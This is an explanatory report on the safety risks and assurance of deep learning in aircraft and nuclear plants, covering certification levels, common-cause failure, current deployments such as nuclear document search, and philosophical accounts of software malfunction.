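# Deep learning in aviation and nuclear power: safety risks and assurance

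## When is a system safety-critical, and what changes when part of it is learned?

In deep learning, engineers build software by training a neural network on examples instead of writing the program's rules themselves. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and training sets those numbers. Companies and researchers use deep learning, or propose to use it, for tasks in aircraft and nuclear power plants, where a wrong output can kill people. Engineers in both industries have long-established methods for deciding how dependable equipment must be and for showing that it meets that standard. They developed those methods for hardware that wears out and software that people write, and a trained network fits neither description well.

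A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously harm the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, lists flight control, engine control and collision avoidance among its aviation examples, and reactor control, emergency shutdown and cooling among its nuclear ones. The committee treats safety as a matter of degree. Engineers estimate how often a harm would occur and how bad it would be, combine the two into a measure of risk, and call the system safe if the risk is below what society will tolerate. That threshold changes over time. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted far more danger than airline passengers do today.

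Airliners do very well by this measure. The National Academies quote an industry figure of 0.11 per million flights for the risk of death on a commercial jet in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would wait about 25,000 years, on average, for a fatal accident. A learned component must not worsen that record, but even rare failures could do so. A landing aid that killed everyone aboard once in a million flights would, on its own, raise the 2022 risk about tenfold.

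### How aviation grades danger

Aviation engineers consider what would happen if each function of an aeroplane stopped working or worked wrongly, and they call each outcome a failure condition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits how often each may occur. The last column below gives the design assurance level that normally goes with each class. This level, from A to E, sets how rigorously engineers must develop the software concerned.

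| Class | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
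| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | A |

The target in the bottom row, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA trace it to British regulators' work on Concorde. The regulators took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, so they limited accidents from all system faults together to one per ten million hours. Because adding up every hazard proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure therefore rests on two rough estimates and a convenient assumption, and the FAA keep it because aircraft designed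 with its help have proved acceptably safe in service.

An applicant cannot satisfy the FAA with this arithmetic alone. With a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and the FAA counts a group of failures as one unless engineers can show that they are independent. The probabilities also apply only to hazards that statistics can describe, such as a pump wearing out. The FAA classes a mistake in the requirements, design or code as an "error" rather than a failure.

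Engineers used to find errors in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that errors have been found and corrected. The more severe the failure condition, the stricter the work must be. For software, nobody directly measures the one-in-a-billion failure probability. Regulators accept the developers' completion of the work required for Level A as grounds for confidence.

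### How nuclear engineers grade it

Nuclear engineers also sort equipment into safety classes by the consequences of its failure. The names and number of classes differ between countries, but the top class typically includes the equipment that stops the chain reaction, cools the fuel and contains radioactive material after a fault. Equipment in a higher class must meet stricter design rules and receives more scrutiny.

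The classes are based on a principle called defence in depth. Designers put several layers between a fault and a release of radioactivity, and assume that any one layer may fail. Careful design and construction keep faults rare. Control systems return the reactor to its normal state when it drifts. If it drifts too far, a protection system shuts it down and other systems cool the fuel. A containment building and procedures for severe accidents limit how much radioactivity escapes, and emergency plans protect the people nearby.

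A flight control computer works throughout the flight, so engineers can rate it by its failures per hour. A reactor protection system may wait years before it has to act, so they rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Suppose that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and that its protection system fails on 1 demand in 10,000. The reactor would then go unprotected 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Adding a second system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would reduce this to once in 100 million years, if the two systems fail independently.

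That last step assumes the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the first system's failures came from a fault that the second shares, the plant would go unprotected about once in 9 million years, eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and two networks trained on the same pictures are obvious candidates for it.

### A camera that finds the runway

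A neural network could, for example, locate a runway during approach. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the ground ahead several times a second. The network receives one picture as a grid of brightness values and outputs eight numbers, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the runway's four corners in the picture. Ordinary software uses these positions and the runway's known dimensions to calculate how far the aircraft is to the side of the centreline and above or below the proper descent path. The autopilot steers the aircraft based on this result.

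The designers have to state the conditions in which the network is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. Here they might choose:

- paved runways with painted markings, at airports on a fixed list
- daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, no snow on the ground
- an aircraft between five kilometres and 300 metres from the runway, close to the normal approach path.

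Nobody has claimed that the output is right outside those conditions. The National Academies argue that a system should ideally detect when it has left its domain and refuse to operate, and they point out that a detector that relies on machine learning will make errors too. They also use "operational domain" for the range of conditions that the training data covers, which can easily differ from the stated conditions. For example, a team may specify "daylight" but have almost no training images taken facing a low sun.

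If the camera fails and the image goes black, a simple check detects it, and the crew climb away and try again. The worst error is for the network to output four corners that form a plausible runway in the wrong place, such as on an adjacent taxiway, when the aircraft is too low for the pilots to recover. Unless another onboard system detects the error, the autopilot descends toward that position. Under the FAA's definitions, this is a catastrophic failure condition, so the component would start at Level A.

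### How developers assure software that people write

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, defines Level A precisely for conventional code. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with the rules. A developer who uses it should meet every objective for the software's level.

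Much of the work is tracing. *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability*, a guide from the training company AFuzion, describes a chain from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to code and tests. For example, a system requirement might be that the aircraft shall warn the crew if it descends below 200 metres with the landing gear up. The high-level software requirement adds which sensors to use and how fast the warning must come. The low-level requirement specifies the variables and the comparison, and a programmer turns it into a line of code: if altitude is below 200 and the gear is not locked down, sound the warning.

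The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code serves a requirement. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* dates this practice to the standard's previous edition.

Developers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level A they must reach modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning needs three tests. In the first, the aircraft is low with the gear up, and the warning sounds. The second changes only the gear, to down, and the third changes only the altitude from the first test, to high. The warning stays silent in both. Code that no test reaches is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code.

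None of this shows that 200 metres was the right number. If it was wrong, the warning can come too late even if every link is perfect, because the fault is in the specification rather than the program.

### How a network gets its numbers

Before deep learning, as the National Academies recount, engineers designed by hand the visual features that a program would look for. A runway finder of that kind might have searched for long straight edges that converge, and a reviewer could have traced that rule to a requirement. A trained network gets its features from data instead:

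1. People collect pictures of approaches and mark the four runway corners in each. The marks are the labels.
2. A program fills the network with random numbers, called weights.
3. The program runs a picture through the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, usually replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the results on. Eight numbers come out at the end, and at first they are nonsense.
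4. A formula called the loss function measures how far those eight numbers are from the labels, for instance by adding up the squared differences.
5. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. The program repeats this over the whole collection, many times, until the loss stops falling. The engineers freeze the weights and measure the error on pictures that they had held back.

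A network with one weight can illustrate the fifth step. Suppose its output is the weight times the input, the input is 2, the label is 6 and the starting weight is 1. The output is then 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. A large vision network is trained the same way, with millions or billions of weights adjusted at once. The National Academies note that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss of zero on the training pictures would guarantee nothing about new ones.

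If an auditor picks one weight, with the value 0.0317, and asks which requirement it serves, the answer is "locate the runway". The answer is the same for every other weight, because training set them all jointly to reduce the error over all the pictures. What one weight contributes to an output depends on the others, and a second training run from different random numbers can produce an equally accurate network with a quite different value for that weight. Tracing is useful for written code because each line has its own reason to exist. Tracing a network's weights produces millions of identical links, from which the auditor learns nothing.

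Code coverage is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. The program that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, with perhaps one decision, which checks whether a sum is negative. One or two images will exercise every line, so the developer can report full coverage without knowing how the network will behave at another airport.

Opacity means that people can inspect every number in a network and still not know why it gives an output. Nobody can find the gaps and errors in a large network by reading its weights, as a reviewer can by reading code.

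Engineers can still write a requirement for the network as a whole and test against it, for example that the runway corners it predicts must lie within a few pixels of the true ones throughout the operational design domain. But they lose the intermediate steps between that requirement and the implementation. The National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written functional specification. Those examples are always an incomplete specification because nobody can photograph every runway in every light, so safety depends on the assumption that the network also behaves sensibly in conditions that fall between those in the training images. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may be poorly suited to such data-driven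 components.

### The gap between the two fields

According to the National Academies, the best program on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, is 97.0 per cent accurate, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is 99.9999999 per cent. The program's error rate is 30 million times the rate that baseline allows. Based on the state of the field at the end of 2024, the National Academies committee judged that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

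The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first counts photographs, while aviation's one in a billion counts flight hours and covers only catastrophic outcomes. At ten pictures a second, an error rate of 3 per cent would mean about a thousand misread pictures an hour from the runway camera. Most of these might do no harm, because ordinary software can discard a result that disagrees with those just before and after it. But a low sun spoils a whole run of pictures, and the wrong results may then agree with one another. Benchmark accuracy therefore cannot be simply converted into a risk per flight, and a regulator can learn little from a better benchmark score alone.

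The National Academies study found "minimal interaction" between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. Its most important finding was that the two communities need to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures. Machine learning researchers have mostly tried to raise the average score of a single component, and minimising average error will sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Safety engineers start from the rare cases and look at the whole system. The study focused more on cars, medical robots and the power grid than on cockpits or control rooms, but aviation has the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, had already examined whether existing certification standards are compatible with machine learning.

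The committee proposes making the surrounding system meet the target instead of expecting the component to meet it. Engineers can add sensors of another kind, or have the network estimate its uncertainty about each image and ignore images where the uncertainty is high. For the runway camera, the system could compare the runway corners it detects with a position from satellite navigation and abandon the approach if the two disagree. As in the calculation from the nuclear example, the second source helps most when it does not fail on the same approaches as the first.

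## Where is deep learning used or proposed in aircraft and nuclear plants?

Research teams are building real runway cameras like the one in the invented example. Staff at US nuclear plants already search technical documents with language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text. An error would lead to harm through a different chain of events in each case.

The table below uses four stages. In research, a team builds and measures a system, sometimes in test flights, but nobody depends on it. In a trial, staff use it in real work for a limited time. Approved use means a regulator has accepted the system for a stated kind of task, and routine use means people use it in their ordinary work. A tool can reach routine use without specific approval if no rule requires it.

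| Use | How an error could reach people | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance from a camera | Direct control, or advice to pilots | Research (2026) |
| Reactor run by AI | Direct control | Research: planned demonstration (2026) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Protection | Research (2026) |
| Air traffic decision support | Advice to controllers | Research (2026) |
| Reactor fault diagnosis | Advice to operators | Research |
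| Real-time reactor monitoring | Advice to operators | Research: exercise with a mock safety case (2025–26) |
| Aircraft software that is not safety-critical | Advice, if pilots rely on it too much | Approved use permitted (2025) |
| Review of nuclear inspection data | Indirect | Reported in use (2026) |
| Search of nuclear documents | Indirect | Routine use at one plant since August 2025, offered to nearly all US reactors in 2026 |

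### Direct control of aircraft and reactors

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center list visual landing guidance and runway detection among current research topics in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Designers could show a landing network's estimate to the pilots as a line on a display, which the pilots could compare with the view through the window. If the estimate goes straight to the autopilot instead, an error could at worst make the aircraft descend toward the wrong piece of ground. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they have to notice the error while they have enough height to climb away.

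PROMETHEUS, a project at Idaho National Laboratory, aims to demonstrate an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI. According to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, the laboratory announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2026 that also covers reactor design, licensing and manufacturing.

A controller of this kind would probably receive temperatures, pressures, coolant flows and neutron counts. It would adjust the pumps and the control rods, which absorb neutrons, slowing the chain reaction. The worst output would withdraw rods or reduce the coolant flow while the reactor was too hot. A separate protection system should then shut the reactor down, so damage to the fuel would normally require a second failure. This protection is weaker if the two systems share sensors, because one faulty reading could cause both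 to fail.

It is unclear how much authority a human operator would keep. POWER describes the Energy Department's wider plans as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people supervise the AI's work. That fits an autonomous reactor only if the operator's job is mostly to watch and intervene. Some people who sell AI to the industry do not want it to run reactors yet, including Trey Lauderdale, the founder of the nuclear software company Atomic Canyon, who said in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) that there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now".

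### Protection against collisions

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Christensen and colleagues write that it often raises false alarms. Its intended successor, ACAS X, has one version for aircraft with pilots aboard and another for drones. The drone version also gives instructions to turn left or right.

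ACAS X takes its logic from a mathematical model of an encounter, not from deep learning. The model is a Markov decision process, which describes states, possible actions and their uncertain results. A computer used it to calculate a score for every instruction in every state. The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the table of turning instructions by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one common flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

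Researchers therefore train small networks to reproduce the table. For turning instructions, the network receives seven values:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- its bearing and its relative heading
- the speeds of both aircraft
- the time until they are closest
- the previous instruction.

It scores five instructions: no action, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system issues the instruction with the highest score.

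Suppose the other aircraft is on the right, and the table gives a strong left turn 0.8 and a strong right turn 0.3. If the network is wrong by 0.1 on both scores, the left turn still scores higher. If it scores the left turn 0.3 too low and the right turn 0.3 too high, the scores become 0.5 and 0.6, and the instruction is to turn toward the other aircraft. A pilot who can see the traffic has only seconds to decide whether to refuse, and a drone that follows instructions automatically has nobody aboard who could.

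Christensen and colleagues use simplified, open-source versions of the system, so their results do not show that an airline could install it. Their problem has a major advantage over the runway camera because the table contains a reference answer for every listed input. For this reason, researchers often choose these networks as subjects for mathematical proof.

### Advice to controllers and operators

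The German researchers also list air traffic management. A network might use radar tracks and flight plans to predict aircraft paths or suggest a landing order. The controller can ignore the suggestion. At worst, the controller accepts a plan that puts two aircraft on converging paths, and only conflict alarms, the pilots and the aircraft's own collision avoidance systems can then prevent a collision.

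Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (2025). One expected air traffic controllers to receive the same information as today, but without knowing where it came from. A controller who cannot tell a radar measurement from a neural network's prediction does not know how much to trust either.

During a transient, a departure from steady operation such as the loss of a pump, dozens of readings change together and nuclear operators must work out the cause. A diagnostic network would take several minutes of those readings and output the most likely fault. The operators would decide what to do, and could check the diagnosis against their instruments and procedures. The worst plausible error is for the network to name a harmless fault with similar symptoms, such as a bad sensor when the plant is losing coolant,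 which could cause the crew to lose time or take the wrong action.

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US have combined a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID with a language model. The aim, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, is to present diagnoses clearly so that operators can deal with problems faster. The language model may introduce new errors by wrongly explaining a fault that PRO-AID diagnosed correctly.

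Regulators and plant experts have also worked through a hypothetical use of AI for real-time monitoring. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project defined the use and prepared a mock case covering safety, security and environmental protection, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). This let them debate the evidence before any operator depended on the system.

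### Documents, inspection and maintenance

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California is the clearest example of routine use. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced in November 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from Atomic Canyon. The Markup reported that the first users searched only public regulatory documents and that PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later in 2025. A PG&E representative told KCBX (2026), a local radio station, that regular use began in August 2025.

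Atomic Canyon built its models from about 53 million pages published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Models of this type convert passages of text into lists of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts a worker's question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists. A language model can then use those passages to write an answer or summary, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

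Lauderdale told The Markup that this is not risky, because staff can go back to their old search methods if the tool fails to find something. That works when staff know the search has failed. But a search may also return four relevant documents and miss a fifth that contains a warning, with nothing on the screen to show that a document is missing.

A wrong summary can do harm in the same way. It does not alter the original document, as The Markup points out, so a worker who opens the document can catch the mistake. But if an engineer preparing maintenance on the plant's backup generators relies on a summary that omits a step, the technicians might make the same mistake on every generator, and nobody would find out until the plant lost outside power. An error in a summary can therefore indirectly cause a common-cause failure in equipment that contains no AI.

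In Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), a researcher warns that general-purpose language models tend to invent answers when asked for details such as a reactor's thermal safety margins. The university's tool, RADIANT-LLM, cites the document and page number for its information. This makes checking quicker, but a person still has to read the cited page.

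Diablo Canyon's independent safety committee called the tool "positive" after two visits and had no safety concerns at that time. The committee had first learned of the deal from the press. Lauderdale said his company was briefing the NRC voluntarily at that stage and had no official relationship with it. KCBX later reported advice that the committee should review the plans frequently, although people made the decisions and did the checking in the current uses.

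The technology has since spread quickly. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with three industry organisations. It answers questions from technical guidance and finds records of past events at other plants. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News) reported that plants had piloted it for six months and that early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. By October, nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Accepting an offer does not show how much the staff rely on the tool, so this is weaker evidence of routine use than the Diablo Canyon account.

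These tools may expand beyond document search. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026, which would bring its software closer to advising staff on faults. When PG&E announced the original deal, executives at both companies told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct role in construction and operations.

Other nuclear tools affect which problems people look at. Staff record everything from broken chairs to leaking pipes in condition reports, and experienced workers spend tens of hours sorting them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory tool for analysing these reports. Staff can easily correct a report whose urgency such a tool rates too highly, but if it rates a serious leak as routine, the report may sit in a long queue because nobody has a reason to open it.

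The same imbalance affects weld inspection. A network might use ultrasonic echoes from a weld to mark possible cracks. An inspector can dismiss a false mark, but may never look again at a crack the network missed, and the pipe could later break. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) presents a team reviewing component inspection data during a maintenance shutdown as an example of AI already helping.

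In aviation, deep learning is used for predictive maintenance. A network receives engine temperatures, vibration and fuel flow from past flights, and estimates when a part will need replacing. Mechanics can inspect the part and overrule a warning. If the network overestimates how long the part will last, they receive no warning, and the part may fail in flight. Scheduled inspections limit this risk, unless the airline uses the network to justify making them less frequent.

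### Does aviation keep AI out of safety tasks?

Hayes and Skogstad describe aviation as much stricter, stating at the start of their paper that AI is allowed only in activities unrelated to safety and that machine learning is banned in flight. They cite no regulation for either statement, although they reviewed public documents and interviewed ten experts, eight of them in Europe.

The claimed ban, as the paper later explains it, covers only software that keeps learning in flight. AI software on an aircraft comes with a fixed database, according to the paper. The aircraft may collect data during a flight, but developers can use that data to change the software only through further development and recertification. Such a ban would not exclude the runway network, because its engineers froze its weights before installation.

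The limit on AI also changes from "non-safety related" tasks in the paper's abstract to systems that are "not safety-critical" in its body. Many functions are safety-related but not safety-critical, such as those whose failure is classified as major, which require Level C software.

Christensen and colleagues report that other teams have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to Level C for selected applications, including a network that classifies runway signs. This is a research demonstration, not proof that a regulator has approved such a network for service. For the stricter levels, A and B, they agree that the standard methods are insufficient, and they describe the European and US regulators' documents as initial guidance for future certification. The evidence therefore supports restricting deep learning in the most critical functions better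 than it supports limiting it to "non-safety related" ones.

According to a 2023 plan from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, cited by Hayes and Skogstad, AI that assists people or works in a team with them is now starting to be introduced. The agency expects more independent systems, whose decisions a human might be unable to override, no earlier than 2035.

The tools pilots actually use may matter as much as the ones regulators permit. One interviewee said that pilots use attractive but uncertified tools as their main source of information, despite instructions not to. No figures support this account, but if it is right, a tool can influence safety-critical decisions even though its developer never had to assure it for that purpose.

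### What could these systems improve?

Aviation researchers hope for more capacity, lower costs, less work for pilots and, in some cases, direct improvements in safety. ACAS X could reduce the false alarms of the older system, and compressing its tables would help it fit on existing aircraft computers. A drone has no pilot on board to look out for traffic, so automatic avoidance could prevent collisions. A landing camera could give pilots a second check when satellite navigation fails or they have mistaken a taxiway for the runway.

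Better search could help nuclear plant staff learn from earlier mistakes. An engineer with a vibrating pump might find that another plant had the same fault ten years ago, even if that plant described it in different words. PG&E estimates that Diablo Canyon's staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. Engineers are also in short supply, as Axios reported in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), so time saved on searching could go to inspection and repair.

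Most of the benefits that companies have quantified are financial. Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* reports an Energy Department statement that Blue Wave AI Labs' tools save millions of dollars per reactor per year at two Constellation plants. Blue Wave projects savings of up to $80 million a year if all 32 US boiling water reactors used its tool. These figures may well be right, but they do not show whether the tools make accidents less likely.

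A tool's effect on safety can depend on how people divide the work with it. Suppose that inspectors working alone miss 10 of every 100 cracks, and that a network also misses 10. If both examine every weld independently and engineers follow up whatever either one finds, they will miss about 1 crack in 100. If the inspectors instead look only at the welds that the network has marked, they never see the 10 cracks it missed, and they wrongly dismiss about 9 of the other 90. The plant then misses about 19 cracks in 100, compared with 10 when the inspectors worked alone.

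## What does it mean for a system to fail at a level of abstraction?

In the plant where inspectors look only at the marked welds, the fault is in the plan for combining the inspectors and the network, because it treats any unmarked weld as sound. Nothing in the plant has broken, and an engineer could examine the network closely without finding the fault.

People who build a system describe it in several ways, by its purpose, requirements, program and hardware. Any of these descriptions can be wrong, and so can the step from one to the next. Philosophers of computing call the descriptions levels of abstraction, and some have classified how a system can go wrong at each level. Their classifications come from analysing concepts, so they don't include failure rates, but they cover faults that hardware statistics leave out.

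### What counts as a level

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, defines a level as a choice of what to observe. He builds the definition from smaller parts:

- A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take.
- An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of the real feature it stands for.
- A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables.

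One of his examples is a traffic light. For a light in Rome, colour may be the only observable needed, with the values red, amber and green. This leaves out the brightness of the lamp, the height of the pole and how long each colour has been on. In Oxford, colour needs a fourth value because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. The right description also depends on the job it is for, so someone who has to build the light needs a number for the wavelength instead.

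A level of abstraction also needs a rule for which combinations of values can occur. Floridi calls this rule the system's behaviour. For four traffic lights at a crossroads, each with three colours, there are 81 ways to combine the colours, but lights that work properly never show four greens.

It is easy to forget to state what a variable stands for. Floridi imagines two people who both record human height as a number called *h*, one in feet and the other in metres. The two variables share a name and a set of permitted numbers, but they are different observables. In an aircraft, 300 is a reasonable height above the ground in either unit, so a check that rejects impossible values would not catch feet being read as metres, even though 300 feet is only 91 metres.

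The choice of observables also affects which faults people can recognise. Floridi describes watching a game of chess while seeing only the columns of the board, so that captures appear to happen at random. An observer who also sees the rows can follow the game normally. Similarly, suppose the runway camera's engineers record the airport and the visibility for each approach, and the network fails on one approach in 1,000 with no pattern in these records. They then add the position of the sun and find that 1 per cent of approaches face a low sun. The network fails on a tenth of those approaches and on no others. The overall failure rate is unchanged, but the engineers now have a condition that they can test, train for or exclude.

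### Levels side by side and levels in a stack

Floridi's levels of abstraction need not form a hierarchy. A taster describes a wine by its bouquet, colour and acidity, while a merchant describes the same bottle by its maker, region and price, and neither description is built from the other. Computer scientists often use a stricter definition, in which the levels form a stack and each must implement the one above it.

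Ganascia's *Abstraction of levels of abstraction* (2015) compares Floridi's notion with several meanings of abstraction in computer science and proposes a generalised version of it. The study is conceptual and offers no evidence about aircraft or reactors, but the comparison matters for safety because engineers need to know whether they are looking at two views of a system or at a requirement and the thing meant to meet it.

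Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* discusses a related distinction by Colburn and Shute. According to them, mathematicians abstract by neglecting information, whereas computer scientists abstract by hiding it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that a programmer need not know where the machine stores a variable, but a lower level still has to assign it a location.

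A detail that engineers leave out of a requirement can therefore still affect the system's output. If the requirement for the runway camera omits low sun, the network will still produce eight numbers when the sun is low. The training pictures and the resulting weights will determine those numbers, even if nobody decided what they should be.

### Faults in software that people write

The encyclopedia lists six levels for a conventional computer system. The landing-gear warning from the discussion of DO-178C fits them as follows.

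| Level | In the landing-gear warning |
|---|---|
| Intention | Pilots should not land with the wheels up by mistake |
| Specification | Warn the crew below 200 metres if the gear is up |
| Algorithm | Compare the height with 200, check the gear, then decide |
| Source code | The line that the programmer writes |
| Machine code | The instructions that a compiler makes from that line |
| Execution | The circuits that carry out the instructions |

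People judge each level of a system by the level above it. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls something a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If the two disagree, engineers normally change the artefact. Descriptive models work the other way, so a cartographer changes a map that doesn't match the coastline.

In 1950 Alan Turing separated errors of functioning, in which the machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which a sound machine fails to do its job. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, developed this into a fuller taxonomy with four kinds of fault:

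- A *mistake* is a conceptual error. Two requirements may contradict each other, or a designer may misunderstand one, for example by reading "below 200 metres" as height above sea level.
- A *failure* is a material error, in which one level does not fulfil the level above. A design that checks the main wheels and forgets the nose wheel is a failure, because it is incomplete.
- A *slip* is an error of grammar or meaning in the code, such as a missing bracket. Programming tools catch most of these before the program runs.
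- An *operational malfunction* is a hardware fault during operation, such as a memory chip that alters the stored 200.

Later accounts differ on where these faults can occur. According to the encyclopedia, mistakes and failures can occur at every level. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) places them only between the functional specification and the code. Aviation also uses the terms differently. The FAA would call a forgotten nose wheel an error, not a failure.

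An abstraction-level failure is a fault in what people specified or trained a system to represent, or in how one level realises the level above. This definition excludes operational malfunctions but includes the other three kinds of failure. The distinction is useful because spare equipment helps only with operational malfunctions. If a chip breaks in one of three identical warning computers, the other two still warn the pilots, but a badly chosen figure of 200 metres affects all three.

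### Can software malfunction at all?

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that much of what people call software malfunction is not malfunction. They distinguish two ways for an artefact to malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because, unlike other motors of that model, it sometimes fails to start the engine. An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but also causes avoidable harm, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the photographer's hands.

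Floridi and his co-authors argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because all copies have the same design and none can do the job worse than the rest. If a scratched disc spoils one copy, they blame the disc. Their example is a program that was meant to multiply two whole numbers but adds them instead. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12, so no copy is defective by comparison with the others. Given 2 and 2, the program returns the right answer, and a tester who tried only that pair would approve it. They conclude that one should judge each copy against addition, the function the program really has, and blame the design.

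Floridi and colleagues argue that a single copy of a program cannot misfunction. In 2008 a software update for the video game *EVE Online* interfered with a file that Windows needs at start-up, and several thousand computers would not start. There was no normal copy of the update to compare with a bad one. A whole type of program can misfunction in a limited sense, if a comparable program could do the same job without the side effect. Even then, they doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because the cause is always a fault in the design or specification.

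de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the conclusion. In their view it rests on two assumptions: that software engineers completely control what the machine does, and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many other people and programs play a part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary even if no hardware has failed and no designer has erred. Buda and colleagues accept that the two assumptions are too strong, but object that the alternative moves some of the blame to other software engineers, such as the ones at Microsoft who let the game's update delete the file. Other philosophers dispute the category of miscomputation itself and recognise only hardware malfunctions and design errors.

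This disagreement is partly about words, and an accident investigator need not take sides, but both positions apply to the runway camera. Each aircraft in a fleet carries a copy of the same frozen weights, so an image that makes one copy wrongly outline a taxiway will make the others do the same. Replacing the unit will not fix this. But two aircraft may also have lenses of different ages or cameras at slightly different angles, all within permitted limits. Identical networks can then perform differently although no part is faulty, which is the kind of variation de Haas and Houkes have in mind.

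The multiplication example is also harder to apply to a program produced by training. If engineers judged a network only against the function it actually computes, they would never find an error. They need a separate statement of what it should compute, and some philosophers doubt that a trained network has one.

### When examples stand in for the specification

Some philosophers call collecting, cleaning and labelling training data "curing", to contrast it with coding. Buda and colleagues infer from the shift to curing that a trained model has no functional specification level, because its function comes from training and nobody specified it beforehand.

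They conclude that one should not consider a model alone. They divide an ML system into three parts: the training sample, the training engine (the program that adjusts the weights) and the learned model. The training engine is ordinary software with an ordinary specification, and only the learned model has no specification.

The examples do not fully determine how a network behaves. Buda and colleagues point to the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform equally well on a test but contradict one another on particular inputs. If two runway networks each find the corners correctly in 990 of 1,000 test pictures, and their errors fall on different pictures, they disagree on 20 of them. Their scores are identical, so the test gives no reason to prefer either network.

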